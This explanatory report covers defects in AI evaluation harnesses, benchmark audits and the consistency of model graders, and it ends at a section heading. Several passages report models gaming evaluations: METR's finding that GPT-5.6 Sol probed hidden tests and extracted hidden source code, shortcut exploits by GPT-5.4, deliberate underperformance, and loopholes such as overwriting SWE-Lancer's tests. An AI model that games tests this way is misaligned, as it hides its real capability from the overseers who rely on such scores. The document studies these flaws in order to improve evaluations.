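# Homegrown AI evaluation harnesses: common defects, reproducibility and the case for shared frameworks

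## What an evaluation harness does, step by step

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a task, checking its output and recording whether it succeeded. An evaluation harness is the code that loads the tasks, runs the system on each one, grades the results and adds up a score. Some teams build on a shared framework, a maintained and openly available library such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*. Others write a harness for their own use, which people outside the team rarely run or see. These homegrown harnesses often begin small. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes teams that "roll their own eval framework" or start from simple scripts.

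The system under test is now often an agent, a language model that works in a loop: it takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes this possible (prompts, tools, memory and the loop itself). The meaning of "harness" varies. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness", while OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" alone for the scaffold. So "we changed the harness" can mean a change to either the test or the scaffold.

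The scores matter for safety because companies use them to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to reach that level. The evidence came from public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert assessments. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened the safeguards and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, together with its *Safety overview* (2026). If a harness wrongly fails a model on hacking tasks, the score is too low and the model looks safer than it is. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,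 a notice in which the US standards agency sought comments until March 2026.

### From task to report

Suppose a small team wants to know whether a new model programs better than its old one, and an engineer writes a script in an afternoon. The script picks 20 coding tasks at random from a collection of 50, without setting a seed. It calls a hosted model with default settings and runs every task in the same container. To grade each result, it asks a model "is this correct?" and searches the reply for "yes". It counts crashes as failures and prints the average after one run. The script has all the parts of a real harness, but nearly every part has a defect.

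A harness starts from tasks, each with defined inputs and a criterion of success. Anthropic advises adding a reference solution, a known correct answer that passes the grader, to show that the task is solvable and the grader works. The script already goes wrong when it chooses the tasks, because it draws 20 of the 50 at random without setting a seed, the number that fixes the sequence a random number generator produces. Each run therefore uses a different 20, and two draws share only eight tasks on average. An agent that always solves the same 25 of the 50 tasks should score 50%, but about 4 draws in 100 will put it below 35% or above 65%. This random error favours neither model in a comparison, but it can easily reverse the result. Setting a seed would make the draw repeatable but would not make the 20 tasks more representative.

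Next the harness turns the task into a prompt and sends it to the model, along with settings such as temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers). An engineer who accepts the defaults leaves these choices to whoever wrote the library or runs the server. If the defaults change, the score may move and the team will take it for a change in the model. Averaging can't remove this hidden difference in conditions. Scores also depend on which company serves the model. In the tests behind Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, which varied only the company serving an open model, scores differed for every model. Some companies cut answers off below the advertised length limit. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the server, so all three levels performed the same.

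With an agent, the scaffold runs next. It assembles the text that the model reads, interprets each reply as a tool call or a final answer, handles errors, compresses the history when it grows too long and decides when to stop the loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) traces how each of these steps affects the score. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The afternoon script's scaffold is whatever loop the engineer wrote, so its score reflects both the model and that loop. The shared harness of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the scaffold separate from the code that runs the benchmark, so a tester can change one without changing the other.

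A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine in which an agent can run commands. It protects the rest of the computer and gives each attempt the same starting point, provided that the harness rebuilds it every time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for a wiped environment at every trial. The script uses one container for all its tasks, and that container keeps whatever earlier tasks left behind. A half-installed package from task 3 may break task 9, or a leftover helper file may solve it. The errors then depend on the order of the tasks and come in clusters, so the 20 results are no longer independent. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) from previous trials.

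Next, a grader determines whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a set of tests, string matching, a model or a person. Evaluations of code usually run tests. The engineer used a model grader and made two mistakes with it.

- "Is this correct?" sets no criteria and comes with no reference solution, so the grading model has to guess what counts as correct, about code that it never runs. It will pass some wrong work (a false accept) and fail some right work (a false reject), and its verdict on the same work may change from one day to the next.
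- Searching for "yes" misreads the verdict even when the verdict is sound. "Yes, except that it fails on an empty list" passes. So does "No, and yesterday's version was no better", because "yesterday" contains the word. A reply of "Correct." fails.

A tutorial by the UK AI Security Institute uses a stricter check for mathematical answers. The prompt gives the grading model both expressions and tells it to answer Yes or No without any additional symbols. The code accepts only a reply that consists entirely of "yes", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. This prevents stray words from causing false accepts, but it also rejects "Yes." with a full stop. Framework defaults are also worth checking. In one of Inspect's built-in model graders, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another model.

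Scoring turns the verdicts into numbers and combines them, which requires deciding how to count crashes. A lost connection or a container that runs out of memory is little evidence of whether the model can program, but the script counts crashes as failures, so infrastructure problems lower the score. Unlike the random draw of tasks, which can move the score either way, this error only pushes it down. Counting crashes as failures can be defensible. Epoch AI did this with connection errors when it compared servers, since reliability was part of what it wanted to measure, but for the scores it publishes it makes sure that no errors remain, except in pathological cases. Another option is to leave out the affected tasks, but this changes the test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of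 infrastructure problems.

The rule for combining attempts matters as much. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and gets three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, about 42%. Both figures are correct, so readers can't interpret a score unless they know which rule produced it.

The last step is the report. The script reports one average from one run, which doesn't show how much the score would vary between runs, and it saves no records for anyone to examine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends running several trials per item and reporting uncertainty, for example with a confidence interval. It also recommends keeping full logs of inputs, outputs and the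 grader's judgements, along with the model version, provider, exact code version and settings.

### Why agents are harder to test than answers

For a multiple-choice test, a harness needs little more than a prompt and a way of extracting the chosen letter from the reply. An agent may take a hundred steps, and each one changes the situation in which it takes the next. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99 and can never recover from a mistake, it completes the task in 0.99¹⁰⁰ of attempts, or about 37%. At 0.98, the figure is 13%. Real agents do recover from mistakes, so these figures are too low as forecasts, but a small disturbance at each step (a slow machine, a poorly designed tool) can still make a large difference to the final result. Recovery also depends on the scaffold. One that retries failed actions can let a model complete a task that it otherwise never would.

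It is also less obvious what to grade. A good grader checks the database, because an agent may end with the message "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists. Anthropic found that checking whether the agent followed a prescribed series of steps is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Grading the final state can also give the wrong result. On a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test marked it as a failure.

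The harness also limits how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) an agent can use. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents attacked a simulated computer network. Raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Such a score is a lower bound on what the agent can do, and readers cannot interpret it without knowing the budget.

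### Grading again, replaying, re-running and rebuilding

Someone who doubts the afternoon script's average has nothing to check it with. If the engineer had saved everything, an outsider could do several different things, all of which people tend to call "reproducing the result".

Grading the saved work again takes the fewest resources. The agent does not run again and the work is identical, so any change in the verdicts comes from the grader. A replay goes further and reruns the tests on the saved work in a fresh environment. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, does this as part of its normal grading. At submission, its harness collects the relevant files, destroys the environment in which the agent worked, applies the files in a new sandbox and runs hidden checks. Network and scheduling delays can still alter the result. More generally,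 Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* that a test's verdict on a piece of code also depends on the container image, the software packages it can fetch, the network and the limits on processor, memory and time.

A re-run starts the agent again from the beginning under the same recorded settings. The model's answers can still vary, even at temperature zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science attributes this to causes such as how a provider batches requests. The requirement that a re-run produce the same result is therefore ambiguous. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, distinguishes between an experiment's outcome, analysis and interpretation. For the script, these would be the 20 verdicts, the average, and the conclusion that the new model programs better. A re-run may well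 change several verdicts and shift the average slightly without changing the conclusion.

Regrading, replaying and re-running normally use the original team's code, including its mistakes. Re-running the script, for example, would repeat its faulty search for "yes". The strongest check is to rewrite the evaluation from its description, without the old code. If the new version agrees with the original, the result probably does not depend on a quirk in one program. Gundersen's survey of rival definitions of reproducibility supports this ranking, because he counts a definition as more general the fewer things it holds the same. Rebuilding takes a lot of work, though, and a mismatch is hard to interpret, because the cause may be a bug in either version or a gap in the description. A description as brief as "twenty coding tasks, graded by a model" would leave out nearly everything needed to rebuild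 the evaluation.

### Reproducible and valid

A result is reproducible if others can get it again, and valid if the test measures what it claims to measure. Setting a seed, pinning the model version and saving every log help with reproducibility, but the script will still count "Yes, except that it fails on an empty list" as a pass. Real graders have had equally consistent faults. One rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…".

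OpenAI lists problems that can make an evaluation's results invalid and that a faithful re-run would usually repeat. A model may exploit a shortcut in the scoring, refuse the task, know the answer from its training data, be given an unsolvable task, or underperform on purpose. For example, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

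A test can also be valid but hard to reproduce. When experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, the exercise was probably closer to a real attack than any benchmark, but an outsider would struggle to repeat it. Validity still requires some stability, because a test whose score swings by 15 points between runs cannot measure a 5-point difference between models, however realistic its tasks are.

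### Public tasks, private code

A benchmark is public if anyone can get its tasks, and a harness is homegrown if a team wrote the code for its own use. The two are independent, so a team can run public tasks in a homegrown harness or secret tasks in a shared framework.

GPQA-Diamond, a public set of 198 science questions with four options each, shows how much implementations of the same benchmark can differ. Epoch AI found that hardly anyone uses the code that came with it. Evaluators instead write their own version inside a larger system, and Epoch AI compared four that are open to inspection. All four worded the prompt differently, and the default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other. These differences seem to do little harm on such a simple test. Scores for one model ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, which is within the noise for so few questions,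 and developers' published scores match those of independent runs. Agent benchmarks involve many more implementation choices, so there is less reason to expect their scores to agree.

The tasks can be private too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had already been exposed to the material. OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and outsiders cannot simply download and run it.

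An audit that finds broken tests in a public benchmark therefore matters to everyone who uses those tests, whichever harness they run them in. It is only indirect evidence about private harness code, which auditors can rarely inspect.

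## Audits of tasks and grading code

Faulty tests change scores, but they can't be detected from the scores alone. Finding them requires reading the task instructions, the grading code and the transcripts, which record everything an agent did during a run. Several teams have done this for well-known agent benchmarks and found faults in large shares of the tasks. Correcting these faults has changed some scores by ten points or more.

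### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started from 17 agent benchmarks that large AI companies use or that had won academic awards, and combined faults that others had documented with advice from software testing and their own experience of building tests. The checklist has 43 items, according to the team's blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Items on task validity cover whether an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill under test. Items on outcome validity cover whether the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. The rest cover reporting, such as whether the makers disclose known weaknesses.

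The team applied the list to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The team chose the ten for popularity and variety, so the seven-in-ten failure rate is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general. The team also ran experiments to measure how much damage each failure does, since a count doesn't show this.

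The best-known case is τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Doing nothing passes only 6% of the retail tasks. The final database state is correct whenever doing nothing passes, but the score should measure whether an agent can apply the airline's rules, and an agent that does nothing never reads them.

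Other faults let wrong work pass. KernelBench tests model-written programs for graphics chips on random inputs, but it varies only the numbers in those inputs, not their shape or memory layout. Programs that would break on a different shape still pass, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates scores by about 31 points. WebArena, a test of web browsing, relies partly on a model grader, which accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes. SWE-Lancer keeps its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite them without the password. It could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything, though this doesn't show that any published SWE-Lancer score was obtained that way.

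Errors can also lower scores, as they did in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. Its graders check for particular elements on live websites. After the sites changed their layouts, 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section stopped working, and a leading open-source agent scored 28 points too low on that section.

Zhu and colleagues also used the list to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known flaws. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database didn't pause. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. A safety team that relied on the old grader would have overestimated how dangerous its model was.

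### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report from an open-source Python project and grades the fix with tests written by the project's developers. It was meant to be a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

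They judged 59.4% of the 138 to be materially flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix does not need. One task requires a Python tool to read type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task did not describe. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs together, and the task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

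The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks in OpenAI's sample, which were likely to include more broken tests because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. If every task outside the sample is sound, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. Epoch AI has described the benchmark's overall error rate as "relatively low". However, the best models were solving about 81% of the tasks when OpenAI wrote, so faults in 16% could account for much of the remaining 19%.

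Sampling failures also makes an audit more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because a lenient test lets models pass and its task mostly stays out of the sample. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite looked for lenient tests directly and found that incorrect fixes could pass on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within a day, an outsider published an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and called the new benchmark much worse than the old one. Many of the tests barely checked the feature in question. One task requires that people can register without an email address, but every test supplies one. In another, the original developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The tests require this behavior, so a correct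 program fails. One person made these judgments with Claude's help, but the random sample gave the audit a fair chance of catching lenient tests, which OpenAI's selection of failures did not.

OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Agents then inspected each flagged task's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

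The gap between 200 and 249 shows how much the count depends on who reviews the tasks. Engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there would add to both counts.

Models can also pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. The engineers considered 34.1% of the tasks broken, and a model that failed all of those could score at most 65.9%. The top model must therefore have passed some of them, amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses at unstated requirements or memory of the original code might explain others. OpenAI found signs of such memory on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible. One of them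 needed a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced it.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a motive to blame the tests. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for its criticism here, given the outsider's audit and the fact that OpenAI had to retract its own advice.

### Repairing the tasks and scoring again

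Counting broken tasks does not show how much they matter. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which agents carry out at a command line. They repaired the faulty tasks and ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions of the benchmark.

Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks went through human review, review by language models and a search for exploits before release. Buchanan and colleagues still found 28 defective tasks (31%), including 14 that earlier audits and user reports had missed. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve had become defective since release because a software package, website or online service had changed, and eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one fault.

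After the repairs, agents did well on some tasks they had seemed incapable of. The average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on polyglot-c-py, a programming task, and from zero to 53% on sam-cell-seg. Five such tasks accounted for nearly two thirds of all the change on the repaired tasks. A few pass rates fell. On overfull-hbox, a broken build had left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they had been passing bad work. Once the tests had that answer, the pass rate dropped from 53% to 37%.

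Overall scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. Strong agents gained the most, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve in any version. The two weakest agents lost accuracy.

How reassuring this is depends on what the score is used for. The faulty version was good enough to show whether a model belongs near the top or the bottom of the leaderboard, but not to choose between two neighbouring models. It was also not good enough for a company that adopts new safeguards once a model passes a fixed score, because the ranking can stay the same even if every score is several points too low.

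Repairing a task also takes judgement. For 11 tasks whose instructions and tests did not match, the Chinese AI company Z.ai had already rewritten the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. They argue that telling the model what the tests check gives away part of the answer. Two competent teams can therefore repair the same defect and produce tasks of different difficulty.

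A smaller case shows why it helps to separate repairs from other changes. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after people fixed grading bugs and gave it a less restrictive scaffold. The example appears in a passage about faulty evaluations, so a reader could easily credit most of the gain to the bug fixes. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's team, reports the two effects separately. Changing the scaffold to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading, with eight answers regraded by hand and one impossible task removed, raised it to 95%.

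The grading fault came from a reasonable attempt to allow for natural variation. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers over tiny differences in the decimals. Nobody had noticed this while the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader could reject.

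### Successes that the agent did not earn

Reading transcripts led METR to cut its estimate of GPT-5.4's "time horizon" from about 13 hours to about 6. To estimate a time horizon, METR records how long its tasks take human experts, fits a curve of the model's success rate against that time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. False successes on long tasks raise the estimate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs per model. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may contain cheating, and several reviewers then check the flagged runs and rescore them where necessary.

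METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model sometimes used intermediate submissions to discover hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR does not consider its test reliable.

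When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating. Counting every such run as a failure probably understates the model's ability, and counting every one as a success risks overstating it. Reading more transcripts would not settle which figure to use, but it can show how much the estimate depends on that choice.

### How grading errors distort a comparison

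A short formula ties these cases together. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, r the share of those successes that the grader wrongly rejects, and a the share of true failures that it wrongly accepts. The score is then

measured = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The first term represents the successes that the grader passes, and the second represents the failures it wrongly passes. The expression equals a + p(1 − r − a).

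An audit by Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, gives realistic values for r and a. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, made three attempts across ten model configurations, and had a model grader judge independently whether each piece of code solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve's website introduces its own product with slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro (25% and 8%). Datacurve has a strong incentive to find faults in a competitor's benchmark. Any mistakes by the model grader would also count as errors in the tests.

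Suppose these figures are accurate, and one model truly solves 80% of tasks and another 70%. With r = 0.24 and a = 0.085, the better model scores 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.085 = 62.5%, and the other scores 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.085 = 55.8%. The measured gap is 6.75 points, while the true gap is 10.

This holds for any two models that face the same error rates. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the lone a and leaves (p₁ − p₂)(1 − r − a), so the gap is multiplied by 1 − r − a, here 0.675. With DeepSWE's rates the factor would be 0.986 and the gap would stay at nearly 10 points. If r + a reached 1, all models would get the same score, however much they differed. After the repair of Terminal-Bench, gaps between agents widened by about 4% on average, which is the direction the formula predicts. The line that best fits the new scores against the old has a slope of 1.04.

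The formula also explains why CORE-Bench's grading fault went unnoticed for so long. False rejects lower a score by p × r points, so the loss grows as models improve. If the grader rejects 18% of correct answers, an agent that actually solves 20% of the tasks loses fewer than 4 points, while one that solves 95% loses 17.

If tests reject 24% of correct work, by Datacurve's estimate, a perfect model would score 76%, yet OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Correcting that score for false rejects gives a true success rate of 106%, which is impossible. Perhaps 30 tasks were too few to represent the benchmark, or perhaps the 24% is a share of all attempts rather than of correct ones. The top model may also run into false rejects less often than the models Datacurve tested.

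That last possibility is troubling because a weaker model can outscore a stronger one when their error rates differ. Suppose model A truly solves 70% of the tasks and model B 65%, but B has memorized some of the original code from its training and so guesses the function names that the tests expect. If A has the error rates above and B differs only in having a false reject rate of 8%, A scores 55.8% and B scores 62.8%, which puts the weaker model 7 points ahead.

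GPT-5.2's memory of `edit_only` shows how this could happen, and Anthropic describes a case that didn't involve memory. In several tasks in METR's time horizon suite, the instructions were to optimise until reaching a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the target and kept optimising did better. False accepts can also differ between models, since a model that looks for loopholes will find more of them than one that doesn't.

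### What auditors can reach

Auditing by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. COBA, which Suh and colleagues released in 2026 as part of *AgentSuite*, looks for mismatches among a task's user request, tools, expected answer and scoring rules. It combines fixed rules with review by a language model, and its makers report that it closely matches expert reviewers. The pipeline in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same prompts for all 168 benchmarks it audits.

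Buchanan and colleagues report that their automated workflow for finding defective tasks had a precision of 57% and a recall of 71% against the final list of 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks. In other words, 20 of its 35 flags were correct, and it missed eight defective tasks. Since the workflow had helped to draw up the list, an independent check might have given lower figures. On 34 tasks from another collection, all of which people reviewed, 12 of its 14 flags were correct. It missed a wrong reference answer and a grader whose verdict varied by chance. It also missed two bugs in shared grading code, which together affected 13 tasks. One of these bugs made the grader run the agent's program twice.

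Those two bugs are relevant to the case for shared frameworks. Many of the 34 tasks came from older benchmarks that people had rewritten in a common format, and Buchanan and colleagues note that rewriting can introduce new mistakes. When many tasks use the same grading code, a bug in it affects all of them, but a single correction also fixes it for all of them.

These audits don't compare shared harnesses with homegrown ones, because they cover tasks and tests that anyone can read. Faults in private code mostly become public when the owner discloses them, so a lack of reports could mean that the code is good or that nobody outside has checked it. Openness might also make faults easier to correct without making them rarer. Task audits leave out much of what a harness does, such as sampling tasks, setting the temperature and handling crashes. To learn whether homegrown harnesses are worse,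 someone would have to check a random sample of private and public harnesses against the same checklist, with the private owners' consent.

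## Grading the same work twice

A team can check whether a grader is consistent by having it grade saved work a second time. Unlike an audit of the harness, this doesn't require access to the tasks and tests, so it can be done even when outsiders will never see the code. The check matters most for model graders, which teams tend to use where no simple test exists, such as for research papers or answers that may be harmful.

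### From transcript to verdict

A model grader is a language model plus ordinary code. The code builds a prompt from instructions, a rubric (the criteria the work should meet) and the work itself, which may be a final answer or a whole transcript. The model writes a verdict, often with reasons, and the code extracts the verdict and turns it into a number. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example for an agent that searches for hotels. The prompt contains the user's request and the agent's reply, and the model must judge whether the hotels match the requested location. It must reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a score from 0 to 1 and a reason.

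Longer rubrics divide the judgement into parts. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) have one model explore a codebase and write criteria for a good bug fix, each weighted 1, 2 or 3. A second model marks each criterion 0 or 1 without running the code. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the fix meets. For example, a fix that meets criteria weighted 3 and 1 but misses one weighted 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67.

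Grading can become inconsistent at every stage. The grading model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each answer, changing only the random seed, and the ratings varied. Better answers usually scored above 8 out of 10 and worse ones only slightly lower, so even small variations could reverse their order.

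Vague criteria also make grades less consistent, because the grader has to interpret them each time. When Raghavendra and colleagues' model wrote criteria without seeing the code, one criterion was whether the fix changed the file containing certain "HTML generation logic". After exploring the code, the model instead named the class `KeyboardTransform` and the file `transforms.py`, which leaves the grader much less to interpret. When a grader compares two answers, their order and length can also affect its choice.

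A new grader model may apply the same rubric differently, though narrow criteria seem to limit the difference. Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics to pick the best of 16 attempted fixes, and tried GPT-5 mini and three reasoning settings of GPT-5 as graders. The chosen fix was correct in 52.6% to 55.0% of tasks, depending on the grader, with a margin of about 2 points on each figure.

The last risk is parsing, as in the afternoon script's search for "yes". A strict parser would also fail if the hotel grader wrote a friendly sentence before its JSON. Raghavendra and colleagues gave a score of 0 whenever a rubric file was invalid, so the score alone doesn't show whether the formatting or the code was bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no files with parsing errors, but the smaller model Qwen3-32B produced them for 18.2% of tasks.

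### How often verdicts change

To measure stability, Raghavendra and colleagues sampled 100 criteria from each of these two rubric writers and had GPT-5 score every criterion five times on the same fix. They counted a criterion as unstable if its five scores were not all the same, which happened with 2% of Sonnet 4.5's criteria and 9% of Qwen3-32B's. They credit the low rates to their instruction that each criterion should be self-contained and check one thing, but they did not test rubrics written without that instruction.

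Grading each item five times also misses some instability. If a grader passes an item with probability 0.9 each time, all five scores will match in 59% of cases. The 2% and 9% therefore include only items whose scores differed across the five gradings, and more gradings would probably reveal others.

Even a small rate of unstable items can affect many rubrics. If 2% of items are unstable, independently of one another, the probability that a 20-item rubric has no unstable items is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 9%, it is 0.91²⁰, or about 15%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a confusing task may well make several items unstable at once. The unstable items would then be concentrated in fewer rubrics, and more rubrics would have none.

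How much an unstable item affects the result depends on the scoring rule. If the score is an average over 20 items of equal weight, one changed item moves it by 5 points. If every item must pass, one changed item reverses the verdict only when the other 19 pass.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the stricter rule in *Into the Unknown*. They asked AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, under conditions the papers' authors helped set. A submission must be honest (no invented or untraceable results), complete, and up to the scientist's standard, and it must pass every rubric item for all three. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times. The table shows how often all four gradings agreed.

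| What had to match | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Honest or not | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Honest and complete, or not | 100% | 78.8% |
| Passes all three conditions, or not | 100% | 98.1% |
| A single item on honesty | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| A single item on the research itself | 89.7% | 94.9% |

Opus 5.5 was steadier on single items, but its overall grade varied on 22 of the 52 submissions, compared with 7 for Astra. Lee and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5's judgments changed more often on items that decided whether a submission passed, while Astra's changed more on submissions that had already failed for other reasons. Stability on single items is therefore a poor guide to the stability of the final grade. The two scores of 100% are also weak evidence of consistency, because Astra did not find any of the 52 submissions both honest and complete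 and so had no passes to change.

Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a grader by having it compare the same pairs of AI-written evaluation programs three times, naming a winner or declaring a tie each time. All three runs agreed in 76.3% of comparisons, and any two runs agreed in 84.2% on average. Zhou and colleagues compare the 76.3% with a chance level of 33.3%, but that is the chance that two runs agree if each picks one of the three outcomes at random. For three runs, it is 1/9, or about 11%.

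Random picking among equally likely outcomes is too low a baseline, because Opus 4.5 preferred the team's own system in roughly nine out of ten overall comparisons. Two graders that never looked at the programs but each picked the same favourite 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), only about two percentage points below the 84.2% agreement.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this kind of lucky agreement:

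κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each verdict. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would both pass 81 answers and both fail 1, which makes 82% agreement. So

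κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The result is so low because the graders often disagree about which answers fail. They pass the same 85 answers and fail the same 5, but each also fails 5 that the other passes. If a fail means that an answer is harmful, each grader misses half of the answers that the other flags. The same calculation works for two gradings by one grader.

### Graders that look for harm

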